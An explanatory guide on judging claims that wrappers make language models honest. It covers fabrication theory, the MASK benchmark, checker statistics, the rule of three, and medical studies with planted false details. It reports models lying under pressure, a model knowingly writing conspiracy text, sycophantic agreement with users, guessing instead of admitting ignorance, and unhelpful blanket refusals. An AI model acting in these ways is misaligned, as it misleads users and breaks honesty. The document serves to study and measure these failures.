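# How to evaluate claims that a wrapper makes an AI system honest

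## What a wrapper is, and what it means to call an AI system honest

A language model is a computer program that writes by continuing the text it receives, using patterns it learned in training from a very large amount of text. When those patterns do not contain the answer to a question, the model often makes one up, such as a birthday, a court case, or a journal article with authors and page numbers. A fabrication is a specific statement, source or event that the system presents as real but that has no basis. Many researchers say "hallucination" instead, and they define it in several ways.

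A wrapper is anything a developer adds around a model without changing the model itself. It may be a paragraph of instructions, a search engine, or a second program that inspects answers before the user sees them. The same version of the model without these additions is the bare model. Companies, researchers and hobbyists have all claimed that their wrappers make a model honest or stop it from making things up. An evaluator can test such a claim only after settling what "honest" means in it and what counts as a failure.

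### How a language model comes to fabricate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. They asked three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large collection of text. Suppose that collection contains no errors at all. To write only valid statements, the model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones, and for a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a birthday, nothing in the rest of the text helps. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Take a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and let the model's own probabilities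 sort them. Then, roughly,

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting,

less two corrections. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as they do for birthdays (364 to 1). The other is small when the model is well calibrated, so that its probabilities match real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining pushes models that way. For arbitrary facts the bound takes a concrete form: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

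Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but it only partly does. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are scored. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess. Human ratings also encourage this, since *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people whose ratings guide later training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

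As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to decline. This remedy changes the incentive in the test, though, whereas a wrapper is added after training is over.

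### Kinds of wrapper

Most wrappers combine several of the following parts.

| Part | How it works |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The developer places standing text before the user's question, for instance an order to state only known facts. |
| Retrieval | A search program finds documents and pastes passages into the prompt for the model to answer from. |
| Second model as judge | Another model reads the draft answer and passes or rejects it. |
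| Repeated sampling | The system asks the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning. |
| Logic checker | A program translates the answer into formal statements and tests them against written rules. |
| Revision loop | The system returns objections to the model, which redrafts until the answer passes or the attempts run out. |
| Abstention rule | The system declines to answer, or hands the question to a person, when some measure of confidence is too low. |

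The part that decides whether an answer may pass, whatever its type, is the checker.

The birthday example shows that these parts can differ in how well they work on the same question. The prompt already included an instruction to answer only if sure, which failed. Repeated sampling would have exposed the problem because the three dates disagreed, but it can't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time. Retrieval would have worked if the documents contained the date. If they didn't, Kalai and colleagues note, a model trained under right-or-wrong marking still has reason to guess.

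Checkers also differ in how much access to the model they need. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets and grouped them by access. Some use only the text of the answers, including any confidence the model states in words. Others need the model's probabilities for each word, or its internal activity. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually cannot access its internals. More access raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee an improvement, and the usefulness of stated confidence varied widely between settings. A result for one model and one task is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker will work on others.

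An extra step can also add errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a model write clinical notes from consultation transcripts, and had doctors check every sentence. In one experiment, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those. Compared with an earlier prompt that skipped this step, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29, with 25 notes for each version.

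### Four claims inside one word

Suppose a museum closes at five, but its chatbot works from a leaflet that gives the closing time as six. If the chatbot answers "six", its answer is false but faithful, meaning that it agrees with the documents supplied to the system. An answer of "five" would be correct but unfaithful, because it contradicts the leaflet. Asgari and colleagues measured faithfulness, since their doctors marked a sentence as a hallucination when the transcript contained no evidence for it. If a patient misremembered a dose and the note repeated it, that would not count as a hallucination.

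A narrower claim is that the cited sources exist. A program can easily check this by looking up each citation, but a citation to a real article will pass even if the article does not contain the statement it is cited for.

Honesty here means asserting only what the system's own information supports, which is different from being correct. A model that repeats a wrong date it learned in training is honest but mistaken, while one that states a birthday it guessed has no basis for its answer, even if the guess is right. So a vendor who shows that every citation is real, or that answers match the company handbook, may still have shown little about the other things a buyer will take "honest" to mean.

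### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Tests presented as honesty tests have often measured knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure the two separately. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a human-written prompt meant to give the model a reason to misstate that answer. The testers first give the model this prompt. They then ask the question neutrally three times, with related questions for yes-or-no propositions, to establish what the model "believes" in the limited sense of answering consistently. A second model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions. If the reply to the first prompt contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. Agreement between the belief and the known answer is scored separately, as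 accuracy.

Among the ten models in the main list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

MASK's headline score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and the lack of a consistent belief both raise it. By that score Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 73% honest, yet no model in the study was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. MASK also hardly measures fabrication. If a model gives three different birthdays on three attempts, the benchmark treats it as having no belief about the birthday, so its answers can't count as lies. Because MASK tests whether a system contradicts its own beliefs, a wrapper meant to stop fabrication could leave the score unchanged.

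Scores have risen considerably since. On the leaderboard that Scale Labs' *MASK* page keeps for 500 unpublished examples, the best model had reached 96.28% by October 2026 on the same lenient score, with evasions and missing beliefs making up roughly 25% to 35% of replies. Scores still vary widely between models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the model it describes and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Newer models do not always do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest on MASK than its recent predecessors. When a system prompt steered it towards a conspiracy theory, the model identified the claim as false in its reasoning, but judged the request harmless and wrote the text. A later benchmark, Liar's Bench, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), instead tests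 deception detectors on honest and deceptive outputs.

A system prompt is part of a wrapper, so the Anthropic result shows a wrapper lowering honesty. A wrapper can also raise it. When Ren and colleagues put a request for honest and truthful answers ahead of the pressure to lie, two Llama-2 models' scores rose by 12.2% and 8.8%, though many lies remained. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B under a direct order to lie, where an honesty prompt lowered the rate of false claims from 68.4% to 55.7%. Editing the model's weights lowered it to 8.3%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2% by altering the model's internal activity as it wrote. Both weight editing and activation steering change the model, so neither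 is a wrapper, and their results don't support a claim about a prompt.

### What a checker's numbers mean

Imagine a checker that inspects 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The figures are invented.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker approves | 810 | 20 | 830 |
| Checker blocks | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of answers that are wrong before any checking, is 10%. The 20 wrong answers that the checker approved are false approvals. Precision, the share of approved answers that are right, is 97.6% (810 of 830). Recall, the share of right answers that the checker approves, is 90% (810 of 900). If the system abstains whenever the checker blocks an answer, its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 83%.

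If the same checker is used with a worse model, one that is wrong 40% of the time, it still approves nine in ten right answers and one in five wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it approves 540 right ones and 80 wrong ones, so precision falls to 87%. With a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, a checker that approved everything would have a precision of 99%. A high precision figure reported without a base rate may therefore be due entirely to the model.

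Researchers who build detectors, such as Li and colleagues, usually treat the hallucination as the thing to find. Recall then means the share of wrong answers caught, here 80%, and precision means the share of alarms that are justified, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The same checker, on the same answers, can therefore be accurately described as having 97.6% precision or 47% precision. Li and colleagues' main measure, which does not depend on this choice, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. This is useful for ranking detectors, but it does not determine how many wrong answers reach the user, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold. They also leave abstentions out of the scoring.

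Abstentions matter because a system that never answers never fabricates. Kalai and colleagues make this point formally with a model that outputs "I don't know" to everything and so makes no errors. In the table, such a system would put all 1,000 answers in the "Checker blocks" row. It would have no false approvals, but it would also have no coverage and be useless. On a test of factual recall without web access, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, with a nearly unchanged net score. Counting only the wrong answers would make that change look like a plain deterioration, and would make a wrapper look misleadingly good if it caused a model to decline more often.

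### Errors per sentence, errors per document

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, a rate of 1.47%. But doctors sign whole notes. If each sentence has a 1.5% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, a forty-sentence note has about a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.985⁴⁰). The notes in the study averaged about 29 sentences, for which the same calculation gives roughly 35%.

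The formula assumes that hallucinations occur independently, but in these data they cluster. The experiment that split transcripts into facts produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in just 25 of the 450 notes. With clustering like this, more notes are free of hallucinations than the formula predicts. Even if every hallucination were in a different note, only 42% of the notes would contain one. Because the rate varied between set-ups, the 1.47% average across all 18 doesn't describe any one of them. Severity has to be counted separately. The doctors judged that 84 of the 191 hallucinations could change a diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

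### How much a claim has to rule out

The weakest useful claim is that a wrapper leads to fewer fabrications. Testing it requires running the model with and without the wrapper on the same questions, counting errors in the same unit, and reporting coverage for both, since shorter or fewer answers also contain fewer errors. The test also has to rule out chance. Asgari and colleagues report that one prompt change cut major hallucinations by 75%, from four to one. If two prompts were equally good, five independent errors would still be split at least that unevenly in three out of eight comparisons. The improved prompt also produced slightly more hallucinations, mostly minor, than the prompt they had started from.

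A claim that states a rate, such as "99% accurate" or "under 2% hallucinations", needs more evidence. The test questions must resemble those that users will ask, and the builders must not have tuned the wrapper on them. The grader (the person or program that scores the test) must have an error rate far below the claimed failure rate. In MASK, the automated scoring agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a validation sample. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that lies in 60% of cases from one that lies in 25%, but not to certify a failure rate of 1%.

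The claim that a system never fabricates is different, because no number of clean answers can establish it. A run without failures only gives an upper limit on the failure rate (the zero-failure bound). Establishing the claim would take an argument about how the system works. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that doesn't hallucinate, by giving it a database of fixed questions and a calculator and having it answer "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible, since a system that may decline to answer does not have to match the truth everywhere. But the guarantee extends only as far as the database does, and only if its entries are correct. A vendor who promises the same for open-ended questions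 has to show that no fabrication can get past the checker, including on questions nobody has thought to test.

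## A weekend test by one person that found no fabrications

In February 2026, the developer Ademola Balogun spent a weekend trying to get language models to accept false history. *I Tried to Trick 7 AI Models With Fake Facts* (Balogun, 2026), an article on the technology site HackerNoon, describes the test, which used 40 short statements, 20 true and 20 invented. The invented statements included claims that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in mathematics, that the Titanic completed its maiden voyage, and that the First World War ended in 1925. Balogun gave every statement to seven models, all accessed through the same provider, with the same instruction to verify it and then give a verdict of true or false, a confidence level and a brief explanation. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, was set to zero.

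Balogun uses "hallucination" to mean accepting an invented statement as true, and none of the seven models did this. Five judged all 40 statements correctly. Mixtral-8x7B wrongly rejected one true statement and Mistral-Small rejected two, so 277 of the 280 verdicts were correct.

Balogun tested bare models, with no retrieval, filter or checker added, only the wording of the question. Because they made no errors on these statements, a wrapper could only match the bare model or do worse, by making it reject true statements. If a hobbyist had built an "honesty layer" around one of the seven and tried it on the same statements, it would have rejected all 20 inventions, and a post announcing that result would have been accurate. But a layer that did nothing would have got the same result.

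The task was also easy. Judging a made-up statement is different from producing one, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthdays. A model that answers "true" or "false" can fabricate only in its explanation, and Balogun scored only the verdicts. The fate of the Titanic also appears many times in any large collection of text, whereas Kalai and colleagues predict fabrication mainly for facts that appear once or never. Balogun concedes part of this under the heading "What I Got Wrong", saying that the inventions were too obvious and that plausible misinformation would need a different experiment.

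### What twenty clean answers rule out

Suppose a model accepts invented statements of this kind at some unknown rate *p*. The chance that it gets one right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* independent ones right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves open, statisticians conventionally look for the *p* at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

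(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the zero-failure bound, also called the rule of three. For *n* = 20, the exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. A model that accepted one invented statement in eight would still show no failures in twenty trials about 7% of the time.

| Clean answers in a row | Highest rate left open (exact) | 3/*n* |
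|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

The same arithmetic weakens the conclusion Balogun draws from the true statements. He argues that training has made models so cautious about hallucinating that they are "starting to reject reality". His evidence is three rejections out of 140, all from two models. Mistral-Small rejected two of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Five models rejected none, so their true rates could be as high as 14%, but their results show no sign of excessive caution.

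The bound also uses only the count. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that when the count is zero, an analyst should use whatever else is known, and they warn that relying on the upper bound to be conservative may backfire. Hardly anyone would expect a current model to accept one in seven statements as crude as the one about the Titanic, so 14% is probably far too pessimistic for statements like that. But it may be far too optimistic for obscure facts, since the twenty statements were not a sample of such facts.

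### Why seven models do not make 140 tests

Seven models each rejected 20 inventions, but the rule of three can't be applied to the pooled 140 verdicts to get a bound of 2.1%. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the rule requires events to be independent and have a constant probability. Pooling the models violates both conditions.

The models differ, so the probability isn't constant. At best, a pooled figure describes an average over seven products, but a user has only one of them. Every model also judged the same 20 statements after learning from much the same public text, so the verdicts aren't independent. If 10% of all invented historical statements were plausible enough to fool every model, the chance that a list of 20 contained none of them would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%, whether one model read the list or seven did. If the 140 verdicts were independent, the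 chance that no model was fooled would be about one in 2.5 million.

Turns in a single conversation have a similar problem. The model's input at each turn includes everything said before, so a model that has just rejected nine statements is continuing a text in which the answer is always "false". Fifty such turns may provide little more information than the first few. Repeating a question at temperature zero also adds almost nothing, because the model will usually repeat its answer. New questions in fresh sessions do add evidence.

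### Where a demonstration by one person goes wrong

Balogun avoided several common mistakes. He included true statements, which would have exposed a model that rejected everything, and he reported all the results. He also had no wrapper to promote, whereas someone who builds a wrapper and then demonstrates it has more ways to get a false success.

The most common flaw in such tests is showing only the wrapped system. A viewer sees it reject a falsehood and credits the wrapper, although the bare model might have done the same. That is increasingly likely. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives spread by foreign states, with nothing added by the testers. The easiest fix is to put the same questions to the same model without the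 wrapper. If the bare model makes no mistakes, the questions are too easy to show an improvement.

The test can also be biased because one person often writes the wrapper, writes the questions and marks the answers. Builders tend to write questions about the failures they had in mind, and when an answer is ambiguous, they know which mark they want to give it. For Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment*, on a marketing-software company's blog, the author personally reviewed the answers and noted which models repeated false stories about a brand and which used its official FAQ. Some answers blended several sources, and marking those requires judgement. The score is even less reliable when the builder edits the wrapper after each failure and retests it on the same questions, because it can reach 100% without any improvement on new ones.

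The builder can borrow test questions for free. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) published a tenth of the 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, for anyone to use. Public questions can leak into training data, but Artificial Analysis reports in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that 86 models' scores on the current version's public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. The builder can then shuffle the wrapped and bare answers together and ask a friend who doesn't know which is which to mark them.

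The wording of a question can lead a model to answer honestly without any help from the wrapper. Balogun's prompt included an instruction to verify, which is a hint that something may be wrong. People who hold a false belief usually ask questions that assume it is true. In an article published by Stuff (2026), a researcher describes asking ChatGPT about the scene in the film *Good Will Hunting* "with the Hitler reference". The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one vividly. The researcher's group then asked five leading models about scenes that don't exist in films and novels, and found that a model may keep defending a false answer when a user challenges it with facts. According to the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a follow-up nudge increased agreement with the false claim by 28 percent. A demonstrator can fix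 the wording by asking each question as a mistaken user would, taking the falsehood for granted. Medical researchers have done this systematically by planting false details in patient cases.

A useless wrapper can appear to work by chance if the tester chooses which results to report or when to stop. If the underlying model fabricates on 20% of questions and the wrapper changes nothing, a conversation of ten questions will still be free of fabrications 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Somebody who holds ten such conversations has a 68% chance of getting at least one clean transcript to post. A tester who keeps asking questions, adjusting the prompt after each failure to no effect, and stops at the first run of ten clean answers will need about 42 questions on average, which is easily done in a weekend. The tester can prevent both problems by writing down the number of questions before starting and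 publishing every answer.

### When the model changes between "before" and "after"

Many demonstrations compare a bad answer from some weeks ago with a good one from today. The builder wrote the wrapper in between, but the developer may also have replaced the model. AA-Omniscience gives an idea of how much a change of model can matter.

Its questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and the models answer without web access or other tools. The measure that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. Among the rest, it is the share on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partly right one or an admission that it didn't know:

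rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

It therefore measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except those for the two GPT-6.2 models, which come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |
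| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |

Each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, and it was wrong on about 5% of the whole test. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, of 48, which together imply about 65% right and 17% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also guessed far more often. Because the models failed different sets of questions, the rates compare their tendency to guess, not their performance on the same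 questions.

Switching between these models, or between successive models from one company, could change the rate by more than most wrappers are claimed to. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Anyone who wrote an honesty prompt for the older model and tested it on the newer one would have seen guessing fall by almost half, even if the prompt had no effect. Someone who added a prompt while moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra might have concluded that the prompt did harm, because the rate rose by nine points.

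Jackson and colleagues used an honesty prompt in their benchmark, instructing every model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. They report no run without it, so its effect is unknown. But if results can range from 4% to 59% under the same instruction, a demonstration on one model is a poor guide to how a prompt will affect another.

Answers can also shift while the model stays the same. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, so at least part of the improvement probably came from new material on the web. The test may also change. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' net scores fell although the models were the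 same. A simple remedy is to run the wrapped and bare systems on the same day, on the same named version, alternating the questions between them.

### Refusals counted as successes

A tester who counts only fabrications will score every refusal as a success. In the Ahrefs experiment, Claude could see none of the material about the brand and kept replying that the brand didn't exist. The author writes that it "refused to hallucinate in 100% of cases" but adds that this was not particularly useful, a caveat that an advertisement could leave out.

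Even a score that penalises wrong answers may not fully solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues note that a model declining every question would get a net score of zero on AA-Omniscience, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. None of those models declined every question, though one attempted only 42% of them. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately fixes this. The test should also include questions that the bare model answers correctly, because a wrapper that makes the model decline those makes it less useful.

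### The system's own word for it

Some builders discuss a framework for honesty with a model at length, ask whether it is now honest, and offer its "yes" as evidence. That reply is a likely continuation of the conversation whether or not the framework has changed anything. In Balogun's results, the models reported high confidence in 95% to 100% of their verdicts, including the three wrong ones, which is a small example of how unreliable self-description can be. Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh, one of the researchers behind the film-scene study, told RIT that a model sometimes takes the easier path and agrees with the user. It may therefore agree with a builder who hopes the framework works.

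*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, advises people in a closely related position. They have come to believe, over a long exchange with a chatbot, that they and the chatbot have made an important discovery. The post recommends giving the idea to a different model, with memory and personalisation switched off, and asking for a critical assessment without saying whose work it is, because models often validate work that users present as their own. It also recommends deciding how much weight to give the reply before seeing it, and not taking a critical reply back to the original chatbot, which may well talk the user out of believing it.

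A second opinion from a model is still only an opinion, so eggsyntax considers the next step more important, in which the reader states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that would show if it were false, publicly registers the prediction and planned analysis, and only then runs the experiment. This is fairly easy for an honesty prompt. For example, the builder can predict that the prompt will halve the number of wrong answers on 200 borrowed questions without reducing the number of right ones. The number of questions needed depends on the size of the effect.

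One reader of the post argued that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis or an experiment, but agreed that these steps help an outsider persuade sceptics. Another thought it better to engage with a model's criticisms than to decide in advance how much weight to give them. The author replied that people who have been fooled have usually had plenty of feedback on details, and that without some commitment they find it easy to dismiss an unwelcome answer. In the discussion of *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a reader who recognised their own project in the warning signs said they felt crushed, and warned that such advice may also discourage people whose ideas are sensible.

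### What a demonstration is good for

That caution applies to wrappers as well. eggsyntax calls the exploratory stage vital, provided that people know which stage they are in. One person with a free weekend can establish that something is possible. The invented scene from *Good Will Hunting* is enough to prove that ChatGPT could fabricate a scene. A single transcript in which a wrapped model admits ignorance shows that it can do so, and a single fabrication refutes a claim that a wrapper prevents them all. Establishing how often either happens requires a count.

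Small tests also produce ideas worth testing properly. Balogun suspects that models have replaced one kind of error with another. He may be right, though his data can't establish it, and he lists what a better test would need: subtly wrong facts, statements that mix true and false details, and scores for the explanations as well as the verdicts. For example, almost any model will reject the claim that the First World War ended in 1925. A model without the wrapper might accept the claim that the armistice took effect at noon on 11 November 1918, when the actual hour was eleven in the morning, and the test could then show whether the wrapper corrects the error.

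## Medical cases with a planted false detail

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, gave leading language models fictional patient cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. A model failed a case if its answer repeated the planted detail or elaborated on it. The study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025) lists some of the inventions, including a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". One chatbot described the non-existent Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

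### A one-line caution as a wrapper

The researchers then ran the cases again with one line added to the prompt. In it, they warned the model that the information might be inaccurate, and told it to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. This is about the simplest wrapper possible, since it doesn't search for anything or check the answer. In a separate run, they set the temperature to zero. Respan, a company that sells monitoring software for language models, reports that the test covered 300 cases, six models and three conditions, or 5,400 answers in all.

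| Share of cases failed | No caution | With caution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% (47–59%) | 23% (19–28%) |
| Other five models, average | 68% (63–73%) | 48% (43–54%) |
| All six models, average | 66% (60–71%) | 44% (39–50%) |

Respan reports the figures for GPT-4o and for all six models. The middle row, which covers the other five (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large), follows by subtraction. The brackets show 95% intervals for a sample of 300, even in the rows that average several models, because all the models answered the same cases.

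Eyal Klang, a senior author, says in Mount Sinai's announcement that the caution cut errors "nearly in half". GPT-4o's errors fell by more than half, but the average across all six models fell by a third, and the average for the other five by only 29%. Even with the caution, the models accepted more than four in ten of the false details. So the study is good evidence that a prompt can reduce this type of fabrication but doesn't stop it. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help, which suggests that the failures weren't just due to randomness in word choice.

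Every case in the test contained an invention, so the prompt's warning was always justified, and a model that rejected every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. But some real patients have rare diseases, which a useful assistant has to recognise. Anyone who wants to copy the prompt would need cases with nothing false in them to find out whether it makes a model reject real diseases too. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, included ordinary questions as controls. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise and declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions.

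A cautionary instruction can also make a model perform worse. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, told a small open model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions that the model correctly labelled "reject" fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tried only one prompt on one model, so the result doesn't show that cautions generally fail, but it is a reason to test each one.

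### GPT-5 and later models

In *New Model, Old Risks* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5. Without a mitigation prompt, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With the prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. That figure would fit 23 failures in 300 runs, which would give an interval of 5% to 11%.

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the cautionary prompt and better with it. A hospital that compared the models only without the prompt would have chosen GPT-4o, the one that did worse with it. The prompt's effect was about 20 points on average for the five older models, 30 for GPT-4o and 57 for GPT-5. This may be because GPT-5 follows instructions more closely, but these figures can't establish that.

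Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models without wrappers, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 100 questions about orthodontics. Forty-five of the questions contained an invented detail, such as a non-existent bracket system named among real ones. Two orthodontists judged that 26.7% of answers to those questions (interval 21.3–32.8%) contained an error that could change a treatment decision, compared with 1.8% (0.8–4.2%) of answers to the other 55. The scoring rules exaggerate this gap, because the main type of serious error, describing a protocol that doesn't exist, could be counted only on questions with an invented detail.

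The five models' overall rates of serious error ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16% for Llama 3.3. With 100 questions, these differences are too small to distinguish any two models. The models also gave very similar answers to the same question, which confirms that pooling them adds little evidence.

### Why a planted detail gets through

In Balogun's weekend test, seven models accepted none of 20 invented statements, while the six models in the Mount Sinai study accepted about two-thirds of the invented details. Part of the difference may come from the falsehoods used, since a model could have learned from hardly any text that serum neurostatin doesn't exist. The other difference is that Balogun asked the models whether each statement was true.

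Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, explain why this matters with the question "How old is the king of France?" Someone who answers "65" has accepted that France has a king, although nobody stated it. Linguists call the hidden assumption a presupposition and going along with it accommodation. People often accommodate because a correction can embarrass the other person, and a model that learned from human conversation may do the same. The question "Is it true that France has a king?" invites a yes or no, but when the king's existence is presupposed, the listener has to object unprompted while working on a different question.

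Their experiment pairs direct questions with loaded ones about the same political facts. In one example, they asked whether voters resented that the AfD, a far-right German party, opposes permanent border controls within the EU. The party actually supports them. A Llama model replied that there were signs many voters were angry about the supposed opposition.

Having the relevant knowledge doesn't always prevent this. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,365 questions with false premises and found that language models already had the knowledge to rebut them, but that this knowledge had to be activated. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports the same pattern for illogical medical requests. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that models also rejected false claims more readily in direct fact-checking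 than when a prompt presented the same claims as something a person knows.

Madiraju's experiments come closest to isolating the cause, because they keep the missing fact the same and change only whether the question asks about it or asserts it. When asked about the fact, a small Gemma model pointed out 87% of the time that the source didn't contain it. When the question asserted the fact, that rate fell to 49%, and the share of unsupported answers rose from 3% to 27%.

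Whether the model can use the false detail also matters. When one arithmetic problem included the added premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total in dollars because the problem gave no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42. The original problem supported neither premise. Across four models, usable premises lowered the rate at which the model pointed out the gap by 8 to 30 points. An invented laboratory result in a patient's case may have the same effect, since the model can reason from it.

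The $42 answer has a reasonable defence. "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3" can mean "suppose he does", and nobody had told the models to reject false premises. The models were also small, with 2 to 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). But Madiraju notes that the defence is weaker when the premise comes from a retrieved document or another program, which has no authority to stipulate facts. Many wrappers supply that kind of material.

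Allaf and Ozcan found serious errors in 24.8% of answers when the invented item was a detail within a realistic question, and in 29.0% when it was the question's subject. A false detail therefore doesn't seem to need to be buried deeply to cause errors. A question about how to apply an invented protocol still presupposes that the protocol exists.

### Writing questions that invite fabrication

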